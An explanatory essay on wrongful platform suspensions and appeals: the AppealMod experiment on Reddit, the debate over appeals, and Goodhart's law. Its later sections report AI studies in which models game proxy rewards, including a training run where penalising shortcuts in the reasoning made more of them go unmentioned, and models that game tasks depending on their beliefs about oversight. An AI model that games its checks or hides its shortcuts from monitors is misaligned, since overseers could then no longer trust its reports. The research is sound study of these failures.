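On Reddit, volunteer moderators can ban a user from the forum they run, called a subreddit, and the user can appeal by replying to the ban message. Moderators banned more than 4.9 million users this way in 2021. For *AppealMod* (2023), Atreja, Im and colleagues interviewed moderators who complained that a user could appeal in a single sentence, while they had to look through the user's history and ask follow-up questions. One moderator had started asking for at least 200 words as a sign of good faith.

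The researchers built AppealMod, a system that asks for the effort up front. They tested it from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a picture-sharing subreddit with more than 29 million members and, when the design work began, only eight moderators. During the experiment, 880 users appealed against permanent bans. The researchers randomly assigned 438 of them to Reddit's ordinary process, in which moderators see the appeal at once, and 442 to AppealMod. The moderators consented on behalf of the users, who didn't know about the experiment.

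In the AppealMod group, a bot answered each appeal with a link to a form and hid the conversation from the moderators until the user had completed the form. Users copied the reason from their ban message and explained in their own words the rule that had led to the ban. They then described what they had done and why, and said whether they would behave differently in future. Finally, they picked which of five comments the community should allow. Users who finished took a median of just under five minutes. The bot then passed their answers to the moderators, who made the decision.

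| | Ordinary appeal | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Only 30% of the AppealMod group finished the form, so moderators had about 70% fewer appeals to look at. Of the 57 users in the group whose first message an automated tool rated as toxic, 52 did not finish it. A moderator later told the researchers that the answers gave context that was hard to get from a user's Reddit history and saved a lot of back and forth. The moderators wanted to use AppealMod for all ban appeals, but the researchers hadn't worked out how to maintain it reliably.

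Moderators may have saved less than 70% of their work, since the researchers counted appeals and didn't measure the moderators' time. Conversations were about equally long in both groups, with a median of five messages.

Atreja and colleagues stress that moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw under AppealMod, up from 60% under the ordinary process. But among all the people who appealed, the share who got an answer from a moderator fell from 60% to 24%. Whether this drop is a loss depends on which users gave up on their appeals.

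### Did the form deter wrongly banned users?

Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mainly put off insincere and abusive users, because moderators granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups. The success rate was 11.0% for the ordinary process and 9.5% for AppealMod, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But with so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a 41% fall in the success rate to a 28% rise, so the form might have kept anywhere from none to about two in five deserving users from being reinstated.

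Two effects could also have partly offset each other. Some users who would have won under the ordinary process may have abandoned the form, while others may have won only because the form helped them explain themselves. If 15 gave up and 9 others benefited, the number of successful appeals would have fallen by only 6, about the difference the experiment found.

The researchers also found that users whose first messages resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish the form. They trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to r/pics, 846 of which had succeeded, to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. When the predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher, the odds of finishing the form were about 40% higher.

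But a successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean the ban was wrong. The moderators said they were more likely to forgive users who apologised or explained their circumstances, and less likely to forgive those who wouldn't admit a mistake. Users who had broken no rule would have nothing to apologise for, and the form may even be harder for them, because it asks which rule led to the ban and how they would behave next time. Moderators said that talking to users sometimes showed them that they had made a mistake themselves, such as missing a joke. But nobody counted how many of the 90 successful appeals corrected a moderator's mistake and how many gave a second chance to a user who had broken a rule.

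The experiment therefore can't rule out that the form deterred wronged users. Of the 311 people who abandoned it, 259 had sent a first message that the tool didn't rate as toxic. Some of them may have been spammers, but the researchers acknowledge that the form might have been harder for people whose first language isn't English, and they collected no demographic information.

A follow-up could answer the question by having reviewers who don't know each user's group check the original post behind each of the 880 bans and decide whether it broke a rule. The researchers could then compare how many wrongly and rightly banned users finished the form.

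It is also unclear how well AppealMod would work elsewhere. A user banned from r/pics can still look at the pictures and use the rest of Reddit, so they lose relatively little by giving up. Someone who has lost a whole Facebook account has more at stake, so would be more likely to finish a form, innocent or not. The form also depends on a decent explanation of the ban. In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 users who finished said they didn't know why they had been banned, even though the ban message told them. The researchers then had users copy out the reason from the message, and exempted those whose message had left it out. Meta never told Jasmine Ault which rule her Facebook account had broken, so she could not have got past the form's first question.

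Atreja and colleagues chose open-ended questions partly because regret is harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. The experiment ended a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot can now write a remorseful paragraph in seconds, so the same form would probably deter fewer guilty users, and might also deter fewer innocent ones, especially those who struggle to write in English.

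### Do better appeals feel fairer?

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, studied how appeals affect users' opinion of the process. In a large online experiment, they showed people unfavourable moderation decisions and gave them different ways to appeal, or none. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the system and how much control people felt they had. No appeal design did better than having no appeal.

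This is surprising if one thinks that people mainly want to be heard. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and as Atreja and colleagues point out, nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. People may feel differently about a process that sometimes gives them their account back. Still, the experiment suggests that a company can't make a refusal feel fair just by adding a text box.

In their appeals, participants disputed the decision and questioned why platforms moderated content at all, why software was involved and why the rules seemed inconsistent. Many asked for a human reviewer. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports follow-up workshops in which users wanted representation, better communication and more compassion in how platforms designed the process.

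Feeling fairly treated is also different from getting the right answer. People might be satisfied with a mistaken ban if the rejection of their appeal is polite and detailed, or annoyed by a correct one if it is abrupt. AppealMod measured outcomes on real bans, but not how fair users thought the form was. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), a more recent controlled experiment, tested whether changes to reporting tools affected users' sense of consistency, transparency and voice. Those users were reporting other people's posts rather than appealing bans.

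### Douek's case against relying on appeals

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks that regulators put too much faith in appeals of any design. Douek (2021) argued in *Governing Online Speech* that enforcing a rule at the scale of a large platform is always a matter of probability and will produce errors. Douek (2022) argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that lawmakers imagine moderation as something like a court and respond to mistakes by giving users more procedural rights. She calls the result "accountability theatre", because the most important decisions come before any individual case, when a company designs its systems.

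Douek explained the problem in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*. When Facebook tried to ban mask adverts at the start of the pandemic, its enforcement also affected volunteers who were making masks. Facebook could let more adverts through, including some for counterfeit masks, or accept more mistakes like these. An appeal can help one volunteer, but it can't settle which kind of error the company should prefer. Douek estimated that Facebook had taken down about 300,000 items since the interview began.

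Appeals also protect some interests better than others. In one quarter, the Oversight Board received about twenty appeals from people whose own content had been removed for every one from someone who wanted another person's content removed. People care more about their own posts, and as Douek says, there is no reason to think that Facebook was twenty times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up. A company that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would therefore hear far too little about the harassment it had missed. Douek also sees no evidence that giving users more time and information to argue their case makes decisions more accurate, and the extra process is expensive and slow.

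Discord's bug supports her side, because restoring banned accounts one at a time would have left in place a fault that was still banning more than a hundred people a day. Even the easier appeal in the worked example leaves 28 of the 100 innocent users banned.

However, Douek is writing mostly about posts, and her argument is weaker for accounts, because a suspension keeps doing harm until someone lifts it. She told Hendrix that it is hardly worth deciding, six months later, whether a Facebook post should have come down, since the world has moved on. That may be true of a post, but Mark, the father in San Francisco, would still have wanted his emails and the photos of his son's first years.

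### A remedy for the individual

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees with Douek that moderation is a system and that individual appeals often bring too little, too late. But she argues that individual decisions are part of that system, so fixing it requires understanding them too. She worries that presenting the two approaches as alternatives could undo protections that users' advocates fought hard to win. She also doubts that Douek's proposals, which include audits, annual plans and compliance reports overseen by a government agency, would escape the charge of theatre, since people who know they are being watched may put on a better show. And she thinks letting an agency enforce a vague standard of "quality" over speech is dangerous.

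There is also a moral reason to keep appeals. Suppose better design reduced the platform's wrongful bans from 100 per thousand to 20. That would be a great improvement, but it wouldn't help the 100 people already banned by mistake or the next 20. A company that takes away somebody's account for something they didn't do owes that person a correction, however well it treats everyone else.

Douek could accept much of this. In her article, she calls for reforms that go beyond correcting individual errors, but not for abolishing appeals. The disagreement is about where to put money and attention, and the harm done by each wrongful decision matters to that choice. A platform can reasonably spend less on reviewing the deletion of a joke than the loss of a twenty-year-old account.

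Appeals can also help repair the system. According to Hendrix's summary in the interview, Douek's 2022 article acknowledges that individual errors may be a "canary in the coal mine" for a wider failure. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) credits the Board, which works largely from individual cases, with real reforms at Meta and with exposing processes that outsiders couldn't otherwise see. But a company that looks for patterns only in its appeals will miss mistakes that mostly affect people who don't appeal.

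Keller suggests that users might get fairer outcomes if platforms spent their resources on reviewing random samples of their decisions instead of on appeals. Random samples are better at revealing the faults that appeals miss, but they would be a much worse remedy. In the worked example, a random sample of 150 bans would include about 15 wrongful ones, and reviewers would restore 13 or 14 of those users. The same number of reviews restored 54 innocent users when users chose whether to appeal, which is Shavell's point.

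Either method can help more people if the company uses each confirmed mistake to look for others. Suppose 30 of the 100 wrongful bans came from the same faulty rule. With the harder appeal, about 18 of those users would appeal and 16 would win. If the company then traced the rule and rechecked every ban it had caused, it could also find the other 14, including 12 who had never appealed, without waiting for more appeals. It would still have to check for guilty users whom the rule had happened to catch.

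## How far these failures resemble proxy failures in AI training

When a company trains an AI model, it usually can't measure exactly what it wants, so it rewards the model for scoring well on a proxy. Models sometimes learn to raise the score without doing the job. Platforms also act on a proxy when they suspend people over a score. The comparison with AI training fits some wrongful suspensions well and others badly, depending mostly on whether someone is trying to change the score.

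### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They describe four variants, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Anyone who picks out the highest scores will pick accounts that are truly risky, but also accounts whose scores happen to overstate their risk. Suppose a score is an account's true risk plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which in this case simplifies to

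E(risk | score) = score × Var(risk) / (Var(risk) + Var(noise))

An account that scores 6 therefore has an expected true risk of 6 × 1/2 = 3. If a true risk above 4 counts as breaking the rule, only about 8% of the accounts that score 6 have broken it. Better measurement that halved the standard deviation of the noise would raise the expected risk at that score to 4.8 and the share of rule-breakers to about 96%.

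*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that this is the easiest variant to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". A platform that knows how noisy its scores are can calculate the expected risk and act on that instead of the raw score.

The correction works only if the platform also knows what its largest errors look like. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the goal and the measure is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless, and strong when it does harm.

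An invented example shows how a few huge errors can do harm. Suppose software measures risk perfectly for 999 accounts in 1,000, but mistakenly adds 8 to the score of the other one. True risk again has mean 0 and variance 1, and this time an account breaks the rule if its true risk is above 3. If the platform suspends every account that scores above 3, about 57% of the suspended accounts are guilty. If it raises the threshold to 8, hardly any are, because a true risk of 8 is far rarer than a scoring error. Raising a threshold usually improves precision, but not when the highest scores are mostly errors.

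*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when high scores come from unusual situations in which the usual relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its range. A classifier might similarly learn from past cases that close-up pictures of a child's genitals are nearly always abusive. Pictures that parents take for a doctor's video appointment could score just as high, though hardly any of them would be abusive.

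*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, windmills placed using a model of wind speeds may slow the wind. Bans can have a similar effect. If a platform bans only real offenders, a new account opened by a banned user is good evidence of evasion. If it also bans innocent people, many of them will open new accounts too, so the platform's mistakes make that evidence less reliable. A regulator can also change the measure directly. A company that closed its appeals form would reduce its count of overturned bans to zero without making its bans more accurate.

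*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals who respond to the measure, such as the operators who resell access to Claude through thousands of fake accounts. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", in which people earn a regulator's reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

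### How training against a proxy goes wrong

The best-known measurements of this problem in AI date from 2022. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences.

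Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as its proxy score rises. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train much smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

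They optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model wrote *n* answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To measure how hard they had optimised, they calculated how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If *d* is its square root, these formulas fit the gold score well:

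best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes the losses that build up later. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more than that would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

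Noise alone can't explain the fall, because in the regressional formula a higher score always means a higher expected value, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far beyond the lengths where that was true. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons were also more robust to optimisation.

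The gold model stood in for human judgment, so the experiment left out a further gap, between what people choose and what they want. People sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be right. Meta's precision figures have the same gap because they rely on reviewers' labels, which can also be wrong.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that if a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest score does no harm. Suspensions differ from training in this respect because a platform compares each score with a fixed threshold. Adding the same amount to everybody's score would push some innocent people over the threshold, even though the ranking wouldn't change.

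### What newer experiments add

More data makes a proxy safer to optimise against, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, more optimisation no longer helps and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

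*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that went wrong much earlier in its training. Over three early checkpoints, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test, it now missed 141 questions that it had answered correctly before, and correctly answered only 4 that it had missed.

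Google's result from October 2026 concerns a different proxy, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to check for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that doesn't accomplish the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

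If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less often.

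Similarly, a platform that suspends people for using a telltale phrase gives dealers and scammers a reason to drop the phrase and carry on. If they do, the number of flags falls, and a manager who looks only at flags may conclude that the problem has shrunk. People who use the phrase innocently don't know they need to avoid it, so they make up a growing share of those suspended.

Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough for adversarial Goodhart, in which the model deliberately manipulates the proxy. That is no longer a safe assumption. *why do models task game* investigated several recent models and found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether it would get points for partial success. A scammer makes much the same calculation when judging whether a platform will notice a fake account.

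### Comparing the cases

Training changes an AI model to raise its score. Mark didn't change the photos of his son to suit Google's classifier, and most of the other wrongly suspended users weren't trying to affect a score either. The table compares what each system or process measured with what somebody wanted to know, and lists who could correct a mistake.

| Case | What it measured | What somebody wanted to know | Who could correct it |
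|---|---|---|---|
| Google, the fathers | How a photo looked | Whether the photo was abusive | Google's reviewers, who stood by the ban |
| Google, Dunnagan | Signs of bots or hijacking | Whether a genuine user controlled the account | Senior staff, after a viral post |
| Discord | Similarity to listed images | Whether the image was harmful | Reviewers, whose decisions did not lift the bans |
| Meta | Scores, strikes and links between accounts | Whether the user had broken a rule | Appeals staff, often only after press enquiries |
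| Appeals Centre Europe | The disputed post, if the platform sent it | Whether the suspension was justified | The platform, which could ignore the ruling |
| Anthropic | Conversations, locations and payments | Whether the customer had broken a rule | The Safeguards team |
| Uber | Trip patterns and ratings | Whether the driver had committed fraud | The risk team, and courts to a limited extent |
| Reddit | Whether a banned user finished a form | Whether the appeal deserved a moderator's time | Volunteer moderators |

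Every row has a gap between the second and third columns, but a gap alone shows only that the measurement is imperfect. The comparison with AI training becomes informative when someone has a reason to widen that gap.

### When rule-breakers adapt

Computer scientists study this situation under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who then decides how to respond. Let *x* be the Contestant's true features and *c*(*x*, *y*) the cost of appearing to have features *y* instead. If *f*(*y*) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the Contestant chooses *y* to maximise

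*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

with the cost measured in units of what acceptance is worth. The Jury wants its decisions to match the truth about *x*, although it sees only *y*, so it has to choose a rule that still works after people have responded to it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best such rule is computationally intractable in general. Hardt and colleagues showed that the Jury can come very close to it for a natural class of costs.

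Suppose a platform gives each new account a trust score based on things like a confirmed phone number, an identity document and a history of normal use. Fraudsters start at 1, honest newcomers at 3 and established users at 6. Raising a score by one point takes $10 worth of money or effort. If nobody tried to raise their score, the platform could admit everyone with at least 2 points and make no mistakes.

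But an account is worth $30 to a fraudster, who will pay $10 to reach 2 points and would pay up to $30 to reach 4. The platform therefore raises the requirement to 5, which would cost fraudsters $40, so they give up. Established users don't notice the change. Honest newcomers have to spend $20 each to prove they are honest, and any who value the account at less than that will leave.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) prove that, in their model, any gain the institution makes by guarding against gaming increases the burden on the people it classifies. The burden can also fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. For example, newcomers who share a phone or have no passport might have to spend $25 on each extra point instead of $10. They would need to spend $50 in total, so even those who valued the account at $40 would give up, although they were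 as honest as everyone else.

This describes several of the cases well. Google's text-message codes, Anthropic's identity checks and the appeal form on r/pics all make things harder for rule-breakers but can also shut out honest users. Tightening the rules may still be right in all these cases, but a platform that counts only the rule-breakers it keeps out will overestimate the benefit.

Keeping the rule secret may not avoid the problem, even though rule-breakers can't adapt to a rule they don't know. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the Contestant responds to a guess about the rule, and the Jury doesn't know what that guess is. The Jury can then reach wrong conclusions if it uses methods designed for people who respond to the real rule.

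### When a count becomes the target

Employees can adapt to a measure as well. Suppose a manager judges a safety team by how many accounts it removes, and the team can choose between the two thresholds of the hypothetical platform with a billion accounts. The team would remove about 80,000 accounts at the higher threshold and about 1.09 million at the lower one. Lowering the threshold would make its total almost fourteen times as large but catch only 20,000 more offenders, and most of the additional accounts removed would belong to innocent people.

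A target for closed appeals would have a similar effect on reviewers, because the fastest way to close an appeal is to reject it unread. These would be cobra effects, and they would closely resemble reward hacking, since the employees would be raising a number in a way that undermines its purpose.

The public facts don't establish that any of these companies set such targets. Meta's announcement that it had removed 635,000 accounts shows that it counts removals and considers the total worth publishing, but not that anyone's bonus depended on that number. The rejection of Jasmine Ault's appeal within minutes would fit a target for closed appeals, but would fit an automated reply just as well. Better evidence would be an internal document that set a quota, or a jump in rejections just after a quota took effect.

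Legal requirements can become targets too. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) argues that Goodhart's law applies wherever people write down rules, and studies how a language model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit gaps in real regulations because doing so increases its reward. Companies exploited such gaps long before language models did. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employee's presence can become a proxy for someone having thought about the case. When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked what Uber's reviewers had done, it was in effect checking whether they had thought about the cases.

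### Mistakes that Goodhart's law doesn't explain

Many wrongful suspensions would happen even if nobody tried to game the detector. If a crime is very rare, an otherwise good detector can have a precision of 8% on its first day, meaning that only 8% of the accounts it flags are guilty. The flag was never good evidence on its own, so this isn't a case of a good measure breaking down. One could call it regressional Goodhart, since the platform is selecting high values of a noisy score, but the name doesn't add much to the arithmetic. The remedies are the ordinary ones of measuring better, taking the base rate into account and checking flags before acting on them.

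Software faults resemble proxy failures even less. Discord's matching software relied on a proxy, and the chessboard matches may well have been an extremal failure. But the users stayed banned because a bug prevented the reviewers' correct decisions from taking effect. A perfect detector would have avoided the false matches, but a better proxy wouldn't have reopened any account that staff had cleared. The nearest equivalent in AI is a programming error in the training code.

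The analogy also doesn't fit a company that knowingly accepts the mistakes. Suppose a platform's software estimates perfectly how likely each account is to be guilty. The platform would still have to choose a threshold for suspension, and it could choose one that suspends many innocent users because it loses little when they leave. It could also protect advertisers by requiring near certainty before banning them, as Meta reportedly did with suspected fraudsters. In both cases, the measure would work as intended. Users would have reason to object to the company's priorities, but more accurate software wouldn't change those.

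One could defend the analogy by treating profit as a proxy for what society wants from a company. This is partly right, because a regulator that relies on competition to protect users is using a proxy, and companies do optimise against it. But by the same reasoning, almost any selfish decision would be an example of Goodhart's law. An engineer who accepted this argument might also spend a year improving a classifier when the problem is that nobody at the company faces consequences for a wrongful ban.

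Similarly, a platform that could send evidence to Appeals Centre Europe chooses not to because silence has very few consequences, not because it has confused a measure with a goal.

### Appeals as feedback

An appeal closely resembles human feedback in training, since a person reviews what a machine has done and judges whether it was right. But feedback in training is meant to change the machine, whereas a company can grant an appeal and restore the account without changing the classifier.

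Appeals and human comparisons also draw on different cases. Developers can choose which answers people compare, and can deliberately include kinds that are difficult for their reward model to score. Appeals come only from suspended users who decide to appeal, and these users have a stake in the result. A guilty user may lie, whereas an answer in a comparison doesn't usually include an argument for choosing it.

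If a company did train its classifier on appeal decisions, the research on reward models suggests that this would help with some errors more than others. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers collected fresh feedback and retrained the proxy several times along the way. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds improves the final gold score by

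β*d* log *k*

Fresh feedback reduces the losses from moving into unfamiliar cases, but not those captured by α, which include ordinary noise. By analogy, retraining a classifier on appeals could teach it about medical photos but might do little about errors with no pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

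Feedback seems to be more useful when it includes reasons as well as verdicts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared proxies trained on an expert model's feedback. A proxy that learned only from the expert's scores was much less robust than one that also learned from the expert's written comments. Fresh scores corrected the scores-only proxy each time, but the language model over-optimised against it again within 200 steps of further training. An appeals team that records only "overturned" gives its engineers the equivalent of a score. A note that the parent took the picture at a nurse's request would show them what the software had missed.

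All this assumes that the reviewers are right more often than the software. If they make the same mistakes, tuning the software on their decisions can make it less accurate. Suppose a platform tunes its software to produce flags that reviewers uphold. Of its flags on conversations, 80% are correct, and reviewers judge them all accurately. Of its flags on photos of children, only 5% are correct, but reviewers judge from the same photos as the software and uphold every flag. Reviewers therefore uphold all the photo flags but only 80% of the conversation flags, so the tuning shifts the software towards flagging photos.

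| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on conversations | 900 | 500 |
| Flags on photos | 100 | 500 |
| Flags upheld | 820 | 900 |
| Upheld flags that are correct | 725 | 425 |
| Precision of upheld flags | about 88% | about 47% |

The share of flags that reviewers uphold rises from 82% to 90%, which a manager might well report as an improvement. Over the same period, wrongful suspensions rise from 95 to 475.

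In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced this effect in a real model. They trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the automated checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

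They also proved that nobody can detect this kind of error from the training record, however complete it is. The checker gives the same verdicts whether the answers it accepts are all correct or mostly wrong, so the record looks the same either way, and more data from the same checker doesn't help. The proof assumes that nobody has any other information about which answers are correct.

The same reasoning applies to a platform's records of upheld flags and rejected appeals. If Google's reviewers consistently misjudge medical photos, and nobody checks anything beyond the photos, the records will show the software and reviewers agreeing. They would agree whether both were right or both were wrong, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

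Moya and colleagues got around the limit by auditing accepted answers to find out whether they were correct, and using the results in training to push the model away from the errors. The trained model was right 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. So an audit may not need to cover every case to be very useful, at least on a simple task like this one.

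Their audits were never wrong, though, and no platform can count on that. An auditor who looks at the same photo and lacks the same context is only another reviewer. To learn anything new, the auditor needs evidence from outside the original file, such as the nurse's request, the login history or the user's own account of what happened. Mark sent Google such evidence when he attached the police report to his second appeal. It could have led Google to correct the decision about his account, and could also have shown Google that its software and reviewers were making the same mistake.
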